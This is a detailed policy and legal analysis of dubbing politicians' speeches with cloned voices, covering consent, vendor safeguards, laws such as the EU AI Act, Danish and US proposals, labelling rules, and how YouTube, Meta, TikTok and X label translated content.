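There is a little evidence that audiences connect words spoken in a cloned voice with the voice's owner. In *As AIGC voices become common, what remains uniquely human?* (Li, 2026), the Chinese podcaster Mizai describes licensing her voice to products made by ByteDance, TikTok's parent company. Users then put the voice on adverts for products such as frying pans. Some of her listeners assumed somebody had stolen it and urged her to act, and a few stopped following her show. They were fans of one podcast, so this doesn't show how voters would react, but a politician could plausibly be harmed in the same way by a clip she never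 approved.

The disagreement is mostly about whether the public needs the politician's voice or only the politician's words. Subtitles or a stock voice convey the words without implying that the politician took part, and a journalist reporting what a minister told a domestic rally loses very little by using them. A legal veto over the voice is harder to justify, because a politician could use it to block an accurate, clearly labelled dub. Professionals should probably make a habit of using a stock voice when the speaker hasn't agreed, and the law should apply only to clips that mislead.

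That compromise doesn't satisfy everyone, because a stock voice loses the speaker's delivery, which is sometimes the newsworthy part. In those cases a newsroom should play the original speech.

### Accessibility, performers and campaigners

Accessibility is the strongest argument for spoken translation. Voters with poor eyesight or limited literacy can't rely on subtitles, and ElevenLabs' *Strengthening and protecting elections* (2026) makes the same point about printed election leaflets. The company has a commercial interest in the argument, but the need is real. These voters mostly need speech rather than a particular person's voice. Brazil's Superior Electoral Court is using the company's technology to let citizens talk to its "Electoral Assistant", and a service like that can answer questions without copying any politician's voice.

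Some uses do need the person's own voice. In July 2024 US Representative Jennifer Wexton, whose illness had badly impaired her speech, addressed the House using an AI copy of her earlier voice. Blind listeners may also rely on voices to tell speakers apart in a debate, though giving each speaker a different stock voice would largely meet that need.

Performers consider cloning as people who earn a living from their voices. Ji Guanlin, a voice actor who worked on the Chinese dub of *Titanic*, told Li that she opposes "the misuse and unauthorized appropriation of people's voices", not AI itself. She has received invitations to license her voice but has not made a deal, because she wants clearer safeguards first. Mizai did license her voice, partly because her recordings were already public. She preferred a contract with defined terms to the risk of being copied anyway. Politicians also have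 hours of speeches online, which is an argument for their offices to publish approved dubs before strangers make their own.

Voice-rights campaigners want protection for everyone, but their interests diverge from those of journalists because a right that lets an actor remove a fake advert would also let a president remove a translated speech. Trendacosta (2026), of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects to the main US proposal on related grounds, arguing in *Tell Congress* that it would add another layer of internet censorship instead of addressing the real privacy harms of AI replicas. Campaigners can fairly reply that exceptions for news and criticism deal with this, but how well they do so depends on their wording and on who has to prove that an exception applies.

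### What voice companies check

ElevenLabs describes two relevant safeguards. "No Go Voices" compares audio that users upload for cloning with a list of high-risk people, including public officials and candidates, and is meant to block matches. "Voice CAPTCHA" has the user read a newly generated script aloud and compares that live recording with the uploaded sample.

Both checks concern consent to clone a voice. A minister who reads the script proves that she is present and willing to have her voice copied, but the check doesn't cover the Arabic sentences her office generates a month later. The blocklist doesn't distinguish a fabrication from an honest dub by an outsider. It would also block the minister's own staff unless the company made an exception.

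Blocklists also tend to protect some politicians better than others. In May 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested six cloning tools with the voices of eight politicians and got convincing false statements in 193 of 240 attempts. ElevenLabs did better than its rivals at blocking American and British politicians, but it let the researchers clone EU politicians. The company says it keeps expanding the list, and its coverage may now be much better, but a finance minister from a small country is still less likely to be on it than a US president.

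Other companies rely more on promises. Consumer Reports, an American consumer group, found in March 2025 that four of six cloning products, including ElevenLabs, had no meaningful technical check that the speaker had agreed. A user could often just tick a box. OpenAI was more cautious when it previewed its Voice Engine model in March 2024, allowing only a few partners to use it and requiring them to get the original speaker's explicit consent. One partner, HeyGen, used it for video translation. The usage rules OpenAI published in October 2025 forbid using someone's voice without consent in ways that could confuse people about what is authentic, so a clearly labelled dub made without consent might comply.

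HeyGen asks people to record a consent statement on camera before it builds a lasting avatar of them. The Milei clip suggests that HeyGen's translation tool did not require one in January 2024, since neither Milei nor his office seems to have taken part. Dubbing tools in general have this weakness because the software takes the voice sample from a finished speech that the user uploads, and the speaker is not there to read out a consent statement.

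*Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media*, a voluntary industry code that the non-profit Partnership on AI published in 2023, asks people who make synthetic media to be open about how they obtained the subject's informed consent, except in reasonable artistic, satirical or expressive work. An office could follow this by publishing one sentence with each dub, such as "The minister approved this Arabic version after a review by the ministry's translators." The code has no specific rule for translating public officials.

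### Rules for newsrooms and interpreters

Few news organisations have published rules specifically about dubbing interviewees in their own voices, so editors have to work from more general ones. The Associated Press told its staff in 2023 not to use generative AI to add or remove any elements of photos, video or audio. Read strictly, that excludes a cloned dub, which replaces the entire voice track. The rule protects the recording as evidence, and subtitles can translate the speech without changing the sound.

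The British regulator Ofcom's broadcasting code requires that factual programmes not materially mislead the audience, and that contributors normally know a programme's nature and purpose before agreeing to take part. Neither rule mentions translation in a cloned voice, but both are relevant. Someone who agreed to an interview in Ukrainian has not obviously agreed to appear to speak Russian. A producer can settle this at the interview by asking whether the person accepts a dub in a copy of their voice, and in which languages.

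Consent to voice translation matters more for a refugee or a witness than for a head of government. Officials have press offices, and the public has a strong claim to know what they said. A private person may face reprisals if a clip in fluent Russian reaches relatives or soldiers who would never have watched the original. A subtitled version can spread too, but fewer people will mistakenly think the speaker is addressing them directly.

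Interpreters have so far concentrated on warning users about quality and responsibility. In 2024 the SAFE AI Task Force, an American group that includes interpreters and language companies, published four principles for AI interpreting: user autonomy, safety and wellbeing, openness about quality, and accountability for errors and harm. Autonomy includes knowing that a machine is interpreting and being able to ask for a human. This extends consent to the listener, whom voice laws don't cover. An Arabic-speaking delegate who relies on a cloned dub also takes a risk, and can't weigh it without knowing that a machine produced the dub.

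The interpreter's consent matters too. Conference organisers who work with members of AIIC, the international association of conference interpreters, normally need the interpreters' agreement before recording them. If an office records an interpreter's Arabic and converts it into the minister's voice, the interpreter supplies the words, the timing and much of the emotion. The office should ask separately for consent to the conversion, because an interpreter who agreed to a live broadcast may not want to perform as the minister in a permanent video.

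### What the law on voices requires

None of the main laws and bills specifically exempts translation, so the outcome depends on broader exemptions for news, criticism and free expression.

| Law or proposal | Status | Does publishing a cloned voice need consent? | Exemption closest to a translated speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | In force | Not always | Journalism, under national rules |
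| Danish imitation bill | Introduced on 8 October 2026 | Yes, if people could mistake it for the person | Criticism of power; some news reporting |
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | In force since July 2024 | Yes | News, public affairs and comment that the First Amendment protects |
| US NO FAKES bill | Through committee; one senator blocked a quick vote in September 2026 | Yes | News, public affairs and commentary |
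| United Kingdom | No specific voice right | No general rule | Not applicable |

**EU data protection.** A recognisable voice is personal data, and a copy of it can be too. A publisher needs a legal ground to process it. Consent is one ground, but a ministry may be able to rely on its public tasks instead, and a private publisher on its legitimate interests if the speaker's interests don't outweigh them. Political opinions get extra protection, though not where the person has plainly made them public, as a politician does in a speech. EU countries must also reconcile these rules with journalism. The requirement that personal data be accurate could help officials most. If a dub makes a minister appear to promise something she didn't, she could demand a correction even if she had no right to stop the translation.

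Denmark had not yet passed a law giving people ownership of their voices in August, although The News International's *Hollywood stars back UK campaign against AI voice cloning* (2026) reported that month that it had. The culture minister introduced the bill in October, and The News International's *Denmark moves to ban AI deepfakes shared without consent* (2026) noted that it still needed parliament's approval. The bill would allow satire and political criticism unless they amount to misinformation that seriously endangers others, according to Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026).

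An earlier Danish text, the *Draft act amending the Copyright Act*, shows how such a law could treat a dub, although the October bill may differ in its details. The draft bans publishing realistic digital imitations of a person's voice or appearance without consent. It also covers foreigners, so Milei could use it in Denmark. An imitation counts as realistic if people could confuse it with the real person. A clearly marked imitation will usually fall outside the ban, so an honest, well-labelled dub may not need consent. Anyone who reposts the dub without its label could be breaking the law.

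Under the Danish standard, consent has to be voluntary, specific, informed and unambiguous, and the person must give it by a statement or a clear action. A ministry's failure to turn off automatic dubbing would probably not count as consent. The publisher has to prove that the speaker consented. The speaker can withdraw consent at any time, but only for future publication.

The exceptions are hard to apply to translation. A dub that exposes a minister's extreme speech might count as "criticism of power", but a translation made only to inform is not obviously criticism. The news exception seems better suited to reporting on an imitation that is already circulating than to a newsroom's own dub. Enforcement would happen mainly through platforms. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), the draft is meant to trigger the removal procedures of the EU's Digital Services Act,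 which governs how platforms handle illegal content.

Some critics think Denmark was wrong to put the right in copyright law. A question put to the culture minister in the Danish Parliament's *Kulturudvalget (KUU) Alm. del* (2025) cited the copyright scholar Bernt Hugenholtz and pointed to the paradox that copyright traditionally helps people share and exploit works through licences and payment, whereas the new right is supposed to stop sharing. The mismatch is greater for officials, because a minister shouldn't be selling the voice she uses in office. Visser (2026), in *The Dutch and Danish proposals for legislation on deepfakes*, compares Denmark's proposal with one by the Dutch member of parliament Rosemarijn Dral.

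Tennessee's ELVIS Act extended a 1984 law on names and likenesses to voices, including simulated ones. It makes people liable for knowingly publishing someone's voice without authorisation, and also covers tools mainly intended to make unauthorised copies. Its exemptions for news, public affairs, comment and criticism apply only as far as the First Amendment protects the use. A reporter who dubs a governor's public speech would have a strong defence, but might have to argue it in court.

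The **NO FAKES bill** would give everyone in the United States a federal right to control digital replicas of their voice and appearance. The Senate Judiciary Committee voted unanimously on 18 June to advance it, according to McDermott's *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage* (2026). On 30 September, co-sponsor Marsha Blackburn tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Ted Cruz, who had voted for it in committee, objected and asked whether the AI images that Trump shares, or satire from *The Onion*, might violate it, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026).

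Under the US Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), a digital replica is a highly realistic, computer-generated version of an identifiable voice or face. It must appear either in a recording where the person did not perform or in a version of a real performance whose "fundamental character" has been materially altered. An English dub of Milei probably meets the definition, because he never performed in English. The uploader could argue that the clip is only a version of his real speech and that a faithful translation keeps its character, and the text doesn't settle whether that argument would succeed.

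The bill excludes replicas used in genuine news and public affairs accounts, and in commentary and criticism consistent with the public interest. A newsroom would probably be covered, but a private person who posts a dubbed speech with a one-line caption would have a weaker case. The exclusion for documentaries doesn't apply if the replica gives the false impression of being an authentic recording, so an unlabelled dub might not qualify.

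The licence rules matter more for offices that want their own dubs. A licence must be in writing, include a reasonably specific description of the intended uses, and last no more than ten years during the speaker's life. The version introduced in May let an authorised representative sign for a living person, but the committee's version requires the person's own signature, so a press secretary couldn't sign for a minister. That is a good rule for consent to voice cloning, but it doesn't ensure that the speaker agrees to the release of each recording, since "translations of official speeches into Arabic" might be specific enough for a licence that covers hundreds of files.

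Officials could do the most damage through the bill's removal procedure. Once a politician sends a valid notice, a platform has to take down the clip to keep its protection from liability, and video-sharing sites also have to remove later uploads that match it. The uploader can file a counter-notice, for instance by arguing that the news exclusion applies. The platform then restores the clip unless the complainant sues within 14 days, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). An accurate translation could be offline for those two weeks just before an election. A knowingly false counter-notice costs the sender at least $25,000, which might deter an uploader who is right but can't afford a lawyer.

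The bill would override many state claims over digital replicas, but not those that existed by 2 January 2025, so the ELVIS Act would survive. State laws on election-related replicas would also remain. Neither the US bill nor the Danish draft would cover Hitler's voice, because their protection ends no later than 70 years after death.

In the United Kingdom, more than 80 performers, including Nicola Coughlan and Hugh Bonneville, backed the Save Our Voices campaign in August 2026. The campaign is calling for a statutory right in one's voice through a petition and an open letter to the prime minister, Andy Burnham. It also cites research in which 28% of UK adults believed that voice-cloning scammers had targeted them, though many people can't be sure whether a scam call used a clone. Its public arguments concern fraud and performers' livelihoods, so a future law would still have to address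 translated political speech.

Until then, a British politician who objects to a dub has to rely on other laws. Defamation law can help if false words in the dub damage her reputation, and data protection law can help if the dub is inaccurate. Passing off, which protects goodwill against misrepresentation, has helped a celebrity fight a false endorsement, but it suits people who make money from their names. None of these laws would help her much against an accurate, clearly labelled dub.

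Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, has turned to trade mark law. World IP Review's *Denmark targets AI deepfakes with landmark personality rights bill* (2026) mentions, in a related item, experts who warn that a trade mark may offer only a narrow defence. Trade marks mainly govern signs used in commerce, and most people who translate a prime minister's speech aren't selling anything.

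## What does the law require to be marked or labelled?

In the European Union, companies that make dubbing tools have to put a machine-readable mark in the output. An organisation that publishes a dub in a politician's cloned voice probably has to label it, although the EU's guidance on these rules doesn't mention dubbing. India and China also require notices on synthetic speech, while the United States has narrower rules for adverts, elections and phone calls. Most of these laws apply to media that is synthetic or misleading, and none requires anyone to check a translation against the original before releasing it.

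### Two duties under the EU's AI Act

The marking and labelling duties both come from Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which took effect on 2 August 2026 (DLA Piper, 2026). Article 50(2) applies to providers, the organisations that develop an AI system, or have one developed, and offer it under their own name. They must ensure that the system's synthetic audio, images, video and text are "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated".

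Article 50(4) applies to deployers, the organisations and professionals that use such a system. A deployer that makes a deep fake must disclose that AI generated or altered it. The label must be one that people can see or hear without special tools, so the provider's hidden mark isn't enough.

If a ministry dubs its minister's English speech into Arabic with a commercial tool, the tool's maker is the provider and the ministry is the deployer. A ministry that builds its own dubbing system is both provider and deployer.

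An amendment gave providers whose systems were on the market before 2 August until 2 December 2026 to start marking. The labelling requirement had no grace period. Dubs made before 2 August need neither a mark nor a label, so the Milei clip and Fridman's interviews are exempt. A new dub of a 2019 speech falls under the current rules because they go by the date of the dub.

Breaking either rule can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies the limit is the lower of the two, and for EU institutions it is €750,000. Each member state decides how far regulators can fine its own public authorities, so a ministry may face a smaller fine than its dubbing supplier, or none. Anyone who suspects a violation can complain to the national authority.

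The details come from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (20 July 2026). The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

### Text translations need no mark, but cloned voices do

Article 50(2) exempts from marking AI that doesn't substantially alter its input or the input's meaning. Under paragraph 91 of the guidelines, whether an alteration is substantial depends on factors such as whether it affects meaning, style or intent. The examples after paragraph 92 list spellchecking and AI translation of text as minor alterations. The listed changes that need a mark include "Synthesis of realistic speech in a specific person's voice".

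In a cascade system, the transcript and translated text are therefore exempt, and the duty to mark begins when the software generates the cloned voice. But many translation errors arise in the exempt steps. The mark shows that the minister's Arabic voice is artificial, and would be the same if the software had misheard her or dropped a "not".

The exemption for text is based on the assumption that a translation keeps the meaning. Meta's translation that wrongly announced Siddaramaiah's death did not, so on a strict reading it would not qualify today. But a provider has to decide whether to mark a translation before anyone has checked it, so the exemption is workable only if it covers all text translations, accurate or not.

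The guidelines also exempt assistive technologies that turn a disabled person's own words into speech, including custom synthetic voices. Jennifer Wexton's AI voice would probably qualify. A dubbing company probably couldn't claim the exemption by arguing that it, too, only transforms what a person really said. The exemption is limited to tools that help people with disabilities communicate, and the example about a specific person's voice describes cloning almost exactly.

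### Is an honest dub a deep fake?

Under the AI Act, a deep fake is a picture, recording or video that AI has made or altered, that resembles someone or something real, and that "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". Paragraph 113 of the guidelines splits this definition into parts, and the Arabic dub easily meets most of them. AI made it, and it closely resembles a real person, whose voice counts as one of her characteristics. The remaining question is whether it falsely appears authentic or truthful.

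The Commission treats content as authentic if its source and the way it was made are what they seem to be, and as truthful if its facts are correct. A faithful dub is truthful, because the minister did say she might hold talks. It can still falsely appear authentic, because she never said so in Arabic. The definition joins the two words with "or", so a false appearance of authenticity is probably enough to meet it. Under paragraph 114, it doesn't matter whether the publisher meant to deceive anyone.

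Neither the guidelines nor the EU's 2026 Code of Practice on labelling mentions dubbing or interpreting, so what follows is an interpretation of general rules. There are good arguments for requiring a label:

- The Commission's examples of deep fakes include a podcast that clones its regular presenters' voices, and a video of someone resembling a politician giving a speech.
- A radio broadcast with adjusted volume and less noise is not a deep fake, according to another example, if the words and the way of speaking stay the same. A dub changes both.
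- Paragraph 115 takes account of children, older people and others who may be easier to mislead. Some Arabic speakers who see the clip won't know that the minister speaks no Arabic.

The best argument against a label is that the audience may already know from the context that they are hearing a translation. Paragraph 114 requires an assessment of the content as a whole, including where it appears and what its audience expects. Someone who picks Arabic from a language menu on a conference website knows they are getting a translation, just as people watching a dubbed film don't think the actors speak Italian.

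A publisher might also cite paragraph 116, under which minor manipulations don't create a deep fake, because its examples include improving accessibility. But the paragraph concerns insignificant aspects of existing content, and replacing a politician's entire voice track is hard to describe that way.

The context argument works for the conference website but is much weaker for social media, where people share clips without the menu. Publishers only have to plan for the audience they can reasonably foresee, not for every later copy, but for a politician's speech on X that audience is more or less everyone. An office should therefore assume that a dub on social media needs a label.

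A clear notice can also stop a dub from falsely appearing authentic, in which case it may not be a deep fake. The Danish draft on voice imitations has a similar effect. An office that labels its dub is therefore safe on either reading and doesn't have to rely on a regulator accepting the argument from context.

The duty may still apply to a stock voice, because the Commission counts realistic people who could plausibly exist as well as real ones. A synthetic interpreter that sounds human might therefore falsely appear to be a human interpreter, though the guidelines give no example of this.

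### Reviewed subtitles get an exemption that reviewed dubs don't

Article 50(4) also requires a label on AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. The Commission's examples of exempt text include a human-reviewed, AI-supported translation of an article.

Reviewers must at least check the facts. A spelling check isn't enough, and the exception no longer applies if AI makes substantive changes after the review. This exception is the closest the Act comes to rewarding an accurate translation, and it covers only text. If the ministry's translators correct every line, the ministry can publish the subtitles without a label, but it will probably still need to label a dub made from the same corrected text.

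| What the ministry publishes | Hidden mark from the provider | Label from the ministry |
|---|---|---|
| AI subtitles that nobody reviewed | No | Probably |
| AI subtitles reviewed by a translator, with a responsible editor | No | No |
| Cloned-voice dub that nobody reviewed | Yes | Probably |
| Cloned-voice dub reviewed by a translator | Yes | Probably |
| Invented speech in the cloned voice | Yes | Yes |

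This difference can reasonably be defended, because the label on a dub concerns the voice, which remains artificial however carefully the dub is reviewed. But it means that a ministry that checks its translations carefully publishes the same notice as one that does not.

### Who has to add the label

Private individuals usually don't have to label AI voice translations. The labelling duty excludes people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes, and the guidelines explicitly apply this exclusion to deep fakes that individuals share on social media in a personal capacity. Someone who posted a clip like Slodov's today might not have to label it, although the company behind the tool would have to mark it. The exclusion ends when the activity regularly brings in money, so an account that regularly earns advertising income from translated speeches would count as professional.

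When an office hires an agency, responsibility depends on who decides how to use AI. A ministry is probably a deployer if it orders a dub in the minister's cloned voice, but probably not if it orders an Arabic version and leaves the method to the agency.

It is harder to identify the deployer when dubbing is automatic. A deployer is whoever takes responsibility for the decision to use the system and for how it is used. Platforms and broadcasters that only pass on other people's content are not deployers, but YouTube creates automatic dubs with its own software. A ministry that knows about the feature and leaves it on has arguably decided to use it. If the ministry never noticed the setting, YouTube may be the deployer. The Commission gives no example that settles this.

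The rules also apply to deployers outside the EU that foresee people in the EU seeing the content, and posting it on the open internet counts. A foreign ministry that posts a dub on X is therefore formally covered, though a regulator seems very unlikely to fine another government.

### What the label has to look and sound like

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), published in June, sets out the practical details. It is voluntary, but organisations that don't sign it have to show in some other way that they comply with the law. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the code is adequate for demonstrating compliance, according to Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act* (2026).

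A deployer that signs the Code puts an icon with the letters "AI" on a deep fake video. It appears at the start, then at regular intervals where possible, and at least after interruptions such as advertising breaks. The icon should normally be part of the picture, so that a 20-second clip cut from the middle is more likely to include it. For sound without a picture, the deployer plays a short spoken notice at the beginning and repeats it where appropriate.

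The spoken notice can be in the language of the content or in English. A ministry could therefore put an English notice on an Arabic radio dub, and many listeners wouldn't understand it. But the Code also requires signatories to consider their audience's language skills, so a notice in Arabic is the safer choice.

There are separate icons for "generated" and "modified" content. A dub over genuine footage would normally get "modified", as would an invented speech over the same footage. The Code encourages publishers to state what AI has changed. The law firm Philip Lee gives the example of a deepfake video labelled "voices generated with" followed by the AI icon. That suits a dub better than "modified" alone, but it doesn't indicate that the words are a translation. The ministry would have to add something like "Translated from English" itself.

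According to one of the Code's recitals, the label is meant to tell people only that content was artificially generated or altered using AI, not whether it is trustworthy.

Providers who sign the Code generally have to use two hidden marks together, signed metadata and a watermark. They must also offer the public a way to detect the marks, normally free of charge. By 2 February 2027, they have to make their detection tools work with each other, so that a checker doesn't need to try every company's tool. The Code encourages them to record what kind of change the AI made, which would be a natural place to note a translation. The Code mentions translation only as "translation cycles", listed next to paraphrasing among the alterations that marks should survive. The term presumably means translating a text into another language and back.

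### Could live interpreting escape the mark?

Paragraph 88 of the guidelines allows an exemption from marking for some content that AI generates in real time. Several conditions apply:

- The audience consumes the content immediately.
- Nobody records it, stores it or passes it on.
- Marking it is not technically feasible.
- The audience knows that AI generated or altered it.

Video games and virtual reality are only examples, so live interpreting could also qualify in principle. The strongest candidate would be an unrecorded call between two officials who have both switched on translation. The maker of their software would still have to show that it couldn't mark the speech. That would be hard to show because watermarks for synthetic speech, such as SynthID, already exist, though they may not be robust enough for EU law.

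A public speech would almost never qualify, because someone nearly always records it, as happened with Modi's summit address.

The exemption also covers only the hidden mark, so if the live voice is a clone that listeners could mistake for the speaker, the organiser still has to tell them. The organiser must also tell people who join late, since paragraph 143 requires later notices when an audience may miss the beginning. An organiser could show a notice on screen and play a spoken one in each language channel after every break.

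Article 50(1) of the Act also requires chatbots and similar systems to disclose that they are AI. This requirement doesn't cover AI voice translation, because the Commission lists automated translation tools among the systems that don't interact directly with people.

### Rules outside the EU

| Law | What it covers | What it requires | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, 2026 amendment | Synthetic media that seems real | A visible label or a spoken notice, plus metadata | Good-faith translation excluded, with conditions |
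| China, 2025 measures | AI-generated content, including imitated voices | A notice people can perceive, plus metadata | No specific exemption |
| New York, advertising law | Adverts with invented human performers | A conspicuous notice | Exempt if AI only translates a human performer |
| Minnesota, election law | Deep fakes meant to affect an election | No publication without the person's consent | No specific exemption |
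| Washington state, election law | Manipulated media of candidates | A notice that the media is manipulated | Depends on a comparison with the original |
| US telephone rules | AI voices in automated calls | The recipient's prior consent | No specific exemption |

India's amendment took effect on 20 February 2026. According to LexCounsel's *India's 2026 IT Rules on Synthetic Media* (2026), it covers computer-generated or computer-altered audio and video that appears real and depicts a person or event in a way people are likely to take as genuine. Visual content needs a prominent label, and audio needs a notice at the beginning. Large social media companies must ask users whether a post is synthetic and then verify the answer.

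A 2025 draft of the rules would have required a label covering 10% of the content. WITNESS (2025) objected that this could stigmatise legitimate work, including AI-assisted translation by journalists with few resources. The final rules drop the percentage and exclude some good-faith uses. According to Bar and Bench, an Indian legal news site, these include transcription and translation, subject to conditions.

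It is uncertain whether the exclusion covers a cloned voice. A faithful dub is arguably a translation made in good faith, but the other excluded activities, such as formatting and transcription, mostly leave the speaker's voice unchanged, whereas a dub replaces it with one that sounds real. According to Mondaq, editing is excluded only if it doesn't materially distort or misrepresent the content. If a similar condition applies to translation, an accurate dub could go unlabelled, while one that turned "may" into "will" would need a label. An office that doesn't want to rely on the exclusion can add the notice anyway.

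The Indian rules also cut the time platforms have to obey a lawful takedown order from 36 hours to 3, so a platform could remove an accurate translation before anyone had compared it with the original speech.

China's labelling measures have applied since 1 September 2025. They build on earlier rules that mention imitated voices, so they cover cloned dubs. For audio, the publisher can use a spoken notice or a pattern of short and long tones that spells "AI" in Morse code. The file's metadata must identify the content as synthetic and name the service that made it. A provider may supply a file without the audible notice if the user requests this and accepts responsibility for labelling it, but must then keep a log for at least six months.

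*Synthetic Content* (Spivack, 2024) lists translating media among the legitimate uses of generative AI, but few laws in the United States mention it. New York's advertising law is an exception. Since June 2026, anyone who makes a commercial advert there and knows that it contains a "synthetic performer" must disclose this. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for later ones. The rule does not apply if the advert uses AI only to translate a human performer's language.

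That exemption makes little difference to politicians. The law covers commercial adverts, and it defines a synthetic performer as one whom viewers would not recognise as a real, identifiable person, so it does not cover an AI version of a well-known politician, whether translated or not.

Federal phone rules apply to robocalls such as those of Eric Adams. In February 2024, shortly after the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI voices count as "artificial" under the main law on automated calls. Callers therefore generally need the recipient's prior consent to use an AI voice in calls to mobile phones, as they already did for ordinary recorded messages. The ruling doesn't require callers to disclose that the voice is AI. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2025, courts no longer have to follow the agency's reading of that law.

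### Do any of these laws test a translation's accuracy?

More than half of US states have laws on deepfakes in elections, and a few come closest to a test of accuracy. Minnesota's law covers realistic media showing speech or conduct in which the person "did not in fact engage". During set periods before elections, it applies to anyone who knowingly or recklessly spreads such a clip without the person's consent, intending to hurt a candidate or influence the result.

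The wording covers fabricated speech more clearly than dubbed speech. If an opponent dubs a candidate's English speech into Spanish with a clone of her voice, a court could rule either way, because she made the speech but not in Spanish. If she approved the dub, the offence doesn't apply, even if the Spanish version contains a promise that wasn't in the English one.

Washington state's 2023 law is more helpful because a court would have to compare the dub with the speech. To count as synthetic media, a clip must depict something that didn't happen and leave a reasonable person with a "fundamentally different understanding or impression" from the original. If a candidate said she "may" raise a tax, a dub with "may" would probably fall outside this definition, while one with "will" might fall within it. But an opponent could also argue that hearing her speak fluent Spanish is itself a fundamentally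 different impression, which is the same problem as with Adams's calls.

Even there, the law protects only candidates, and only in election communications. The candidate has to go to court, and a publisher can defend itself by showing that it attached the required notice, so a badly wrong dub with a notice would be allowed. These state laws are also vulnerable to free-speech challenges. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law on deceptive election media, and X sued that year to block Minnesota's.

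Lawmakers have good reasons to avoid a general accuracy test. A company knows whether its software generated a voice, but someone bilingual has to compare a translation with the original to tell whether it is right, and reviewers disagree about how to translate rhetoric. A government that could punish inaccurate translations could also use that power against translations it found embarrassing. It would be much easier to require anyone who professionally publishes a dubbed official speech to link to the original recording, but none of these laws does so.

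## What do platforms label, and do labels work?

YouTube and Meta tell viewers when their own software has dubbed a video. When someone dubs a politician with an outside tool and uploads the result, viewers usually see a general AI label or no label. A general label applies equally to a faithful dub and an invented speech, and in experiments such labels tend to lower belief in true content as well as false. A label that identifies the video as a translation and links to the original speech should work better, although none of the experiments below tested one.

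### Dubs that the platform makes

| | YouTube | Facebook and Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Label | "auto-dubbed" | "Translated with Meta AI" |
| Where it appears | Video description | On the reel |
| How to hear the original | Choose another audio track in the player's settings | Select "Don't translate" in the three-dot menu |
| Default for eligible creators | On | Off until the creator requests a dub |
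| Review before release | Only if the creator chooses manual publishing | Optional |

According to YouTube's *Use automatic dubbing*, the "auto-dubbed" label appears in the video's description, which many people never open. Viewers can also set preferred audio languages, so someone may hear a dub without having chosen it. Meta's label is easier to notice. Meta (2025) promises it on every translated reel, and Schwartz reports in *Meta’s AI translation remakes Reels in your language* that it appears in the corner of the picture. On both services, reaching the original audio takes a few taps.

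An office has limited control over these dubs. On YouTube it can read the transcript, preview the audio, and publish, unpublish or delete each language, but it can't edit an automatic dub. If one sentence is wrong, it has to withdraw the dub or upload its own. YouTube may also regenerate dubs to improve them, so an office that has approved a dub should check later that the same audio is still online. Creators on Meta's platforms can review a translation, remove the lip-syncing, delete the dub or report an error, according to 9to5Mac's *Facebook and Instagram now offer AI powered dubbing for video creators* (2025). Rejecting a translation on Instagram doesn't affect the original reel, according to Instagram's *Expanding Translations to More Languages*.

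Neither YouTube's label nor Meta's shows whether a person checked the translation. YouTube knows whether a creator published a dub manually, and Meta knows whether a creator reviewed one first, so both could easily add this. Meta's label also doesn't refer to the voice or the lip syncing, which Meta advertises as making it look like "you're really speaking the language". The small label is the only thing on the screen that corrects this impression.

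TikTok and X don't appear to offer comparable dubbing for ordinary posts. TikTok has a dubbing tool for advertisers, but it bans political advertising. According to PiunikaWeb's *Can you turn off auto translate on X* (2026), X automatically translates the text of posts and shows a "Show original" link beside the translation, and readers can turn off automatic translation only one language at a time. Readers can reach the original text in one tap, which is better than what either video service offers for speech.

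### Dubs that people upload

Someone might use an outside tool to dub the minister's speech about talks into Arabic and upload the video. The four companies have quite different rules for such a video.

**YouTube** requires creators to disclose realistic AI content that makes a real person appear to say something they didn't. But its *Disclosing use of GenAI content* lists "Cloning one's own voice to create voiceovers or dubs" among the minor edits that need no disclosure. If the minister's office uploads the dub, it can reasonably claim that exemption, and viewers may get no notice. If the office instead let YouTube dub the speech and nobody listened to the result, the description would still read "auto-dubbed". The exemption doesn't release the office from any legal duty to label the dub, such as the one the EU's AI Act probably creates.

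YouTube's rule is unclear on dubs made by outsiders. An earlier version required creators to disclose "cloning someone else's voice to create voiceovers or dubs", according to PPC Land's *YouTube introduces mandatory disclosure for AI content*. The current examples leave this out, though YouTube warns that its list is incomplete. The answer now depends on whether a translated sentence counts as something the minister said, when she said it only in English. Disclosing the dub is the safer choice for an uploader.

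YouTube may also add a label itself, for instance if its systems detect AI or the file contains C2PA metadata. This presumably means metadata that records the use of AI, since genuine camera recordings can carry C2PA data too. Creators can reverse most automatic labels but not those based on C2PA. An office may therefore get a permanent AI label if it signs its dub properly, but might avoid any label by removing the metadata.

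**Meta** has a broader rule. It may require a label on digitally created or altered audio that sounds realistic, and its examples include a reel narrated by a realistic AI voice. An outsider's dub, the ministry's own dub and a dub in a stock voice would all seem to need the same "AI info" label as an invented speech. Viewers would learn that the Arabic dub was a translation if Meta made it, but only that AI was involved if HeyGen made it.

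**TikTok** comes closest to separating translation from fabrication. Its community guidelines, reproduced in TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026), require a label when AI audio mimics a real person's voice, but not for generic text-to-speech. The uploader can use TikTok's own AI label or a clear caption, sticker or watermark, so "AI translation from English" would be enough. Even with a label, TikTok bans AI content in which a public figure comments on issues "they haven't actually addressed", takes a political stance they never took, or endorses someone they never endorsed. It therefore allows a labelled, honest dub of a real speech but not an invented speech. ConductAtlas (2026), which archives companies' terms, found the labelling rule still in place on 25 September.

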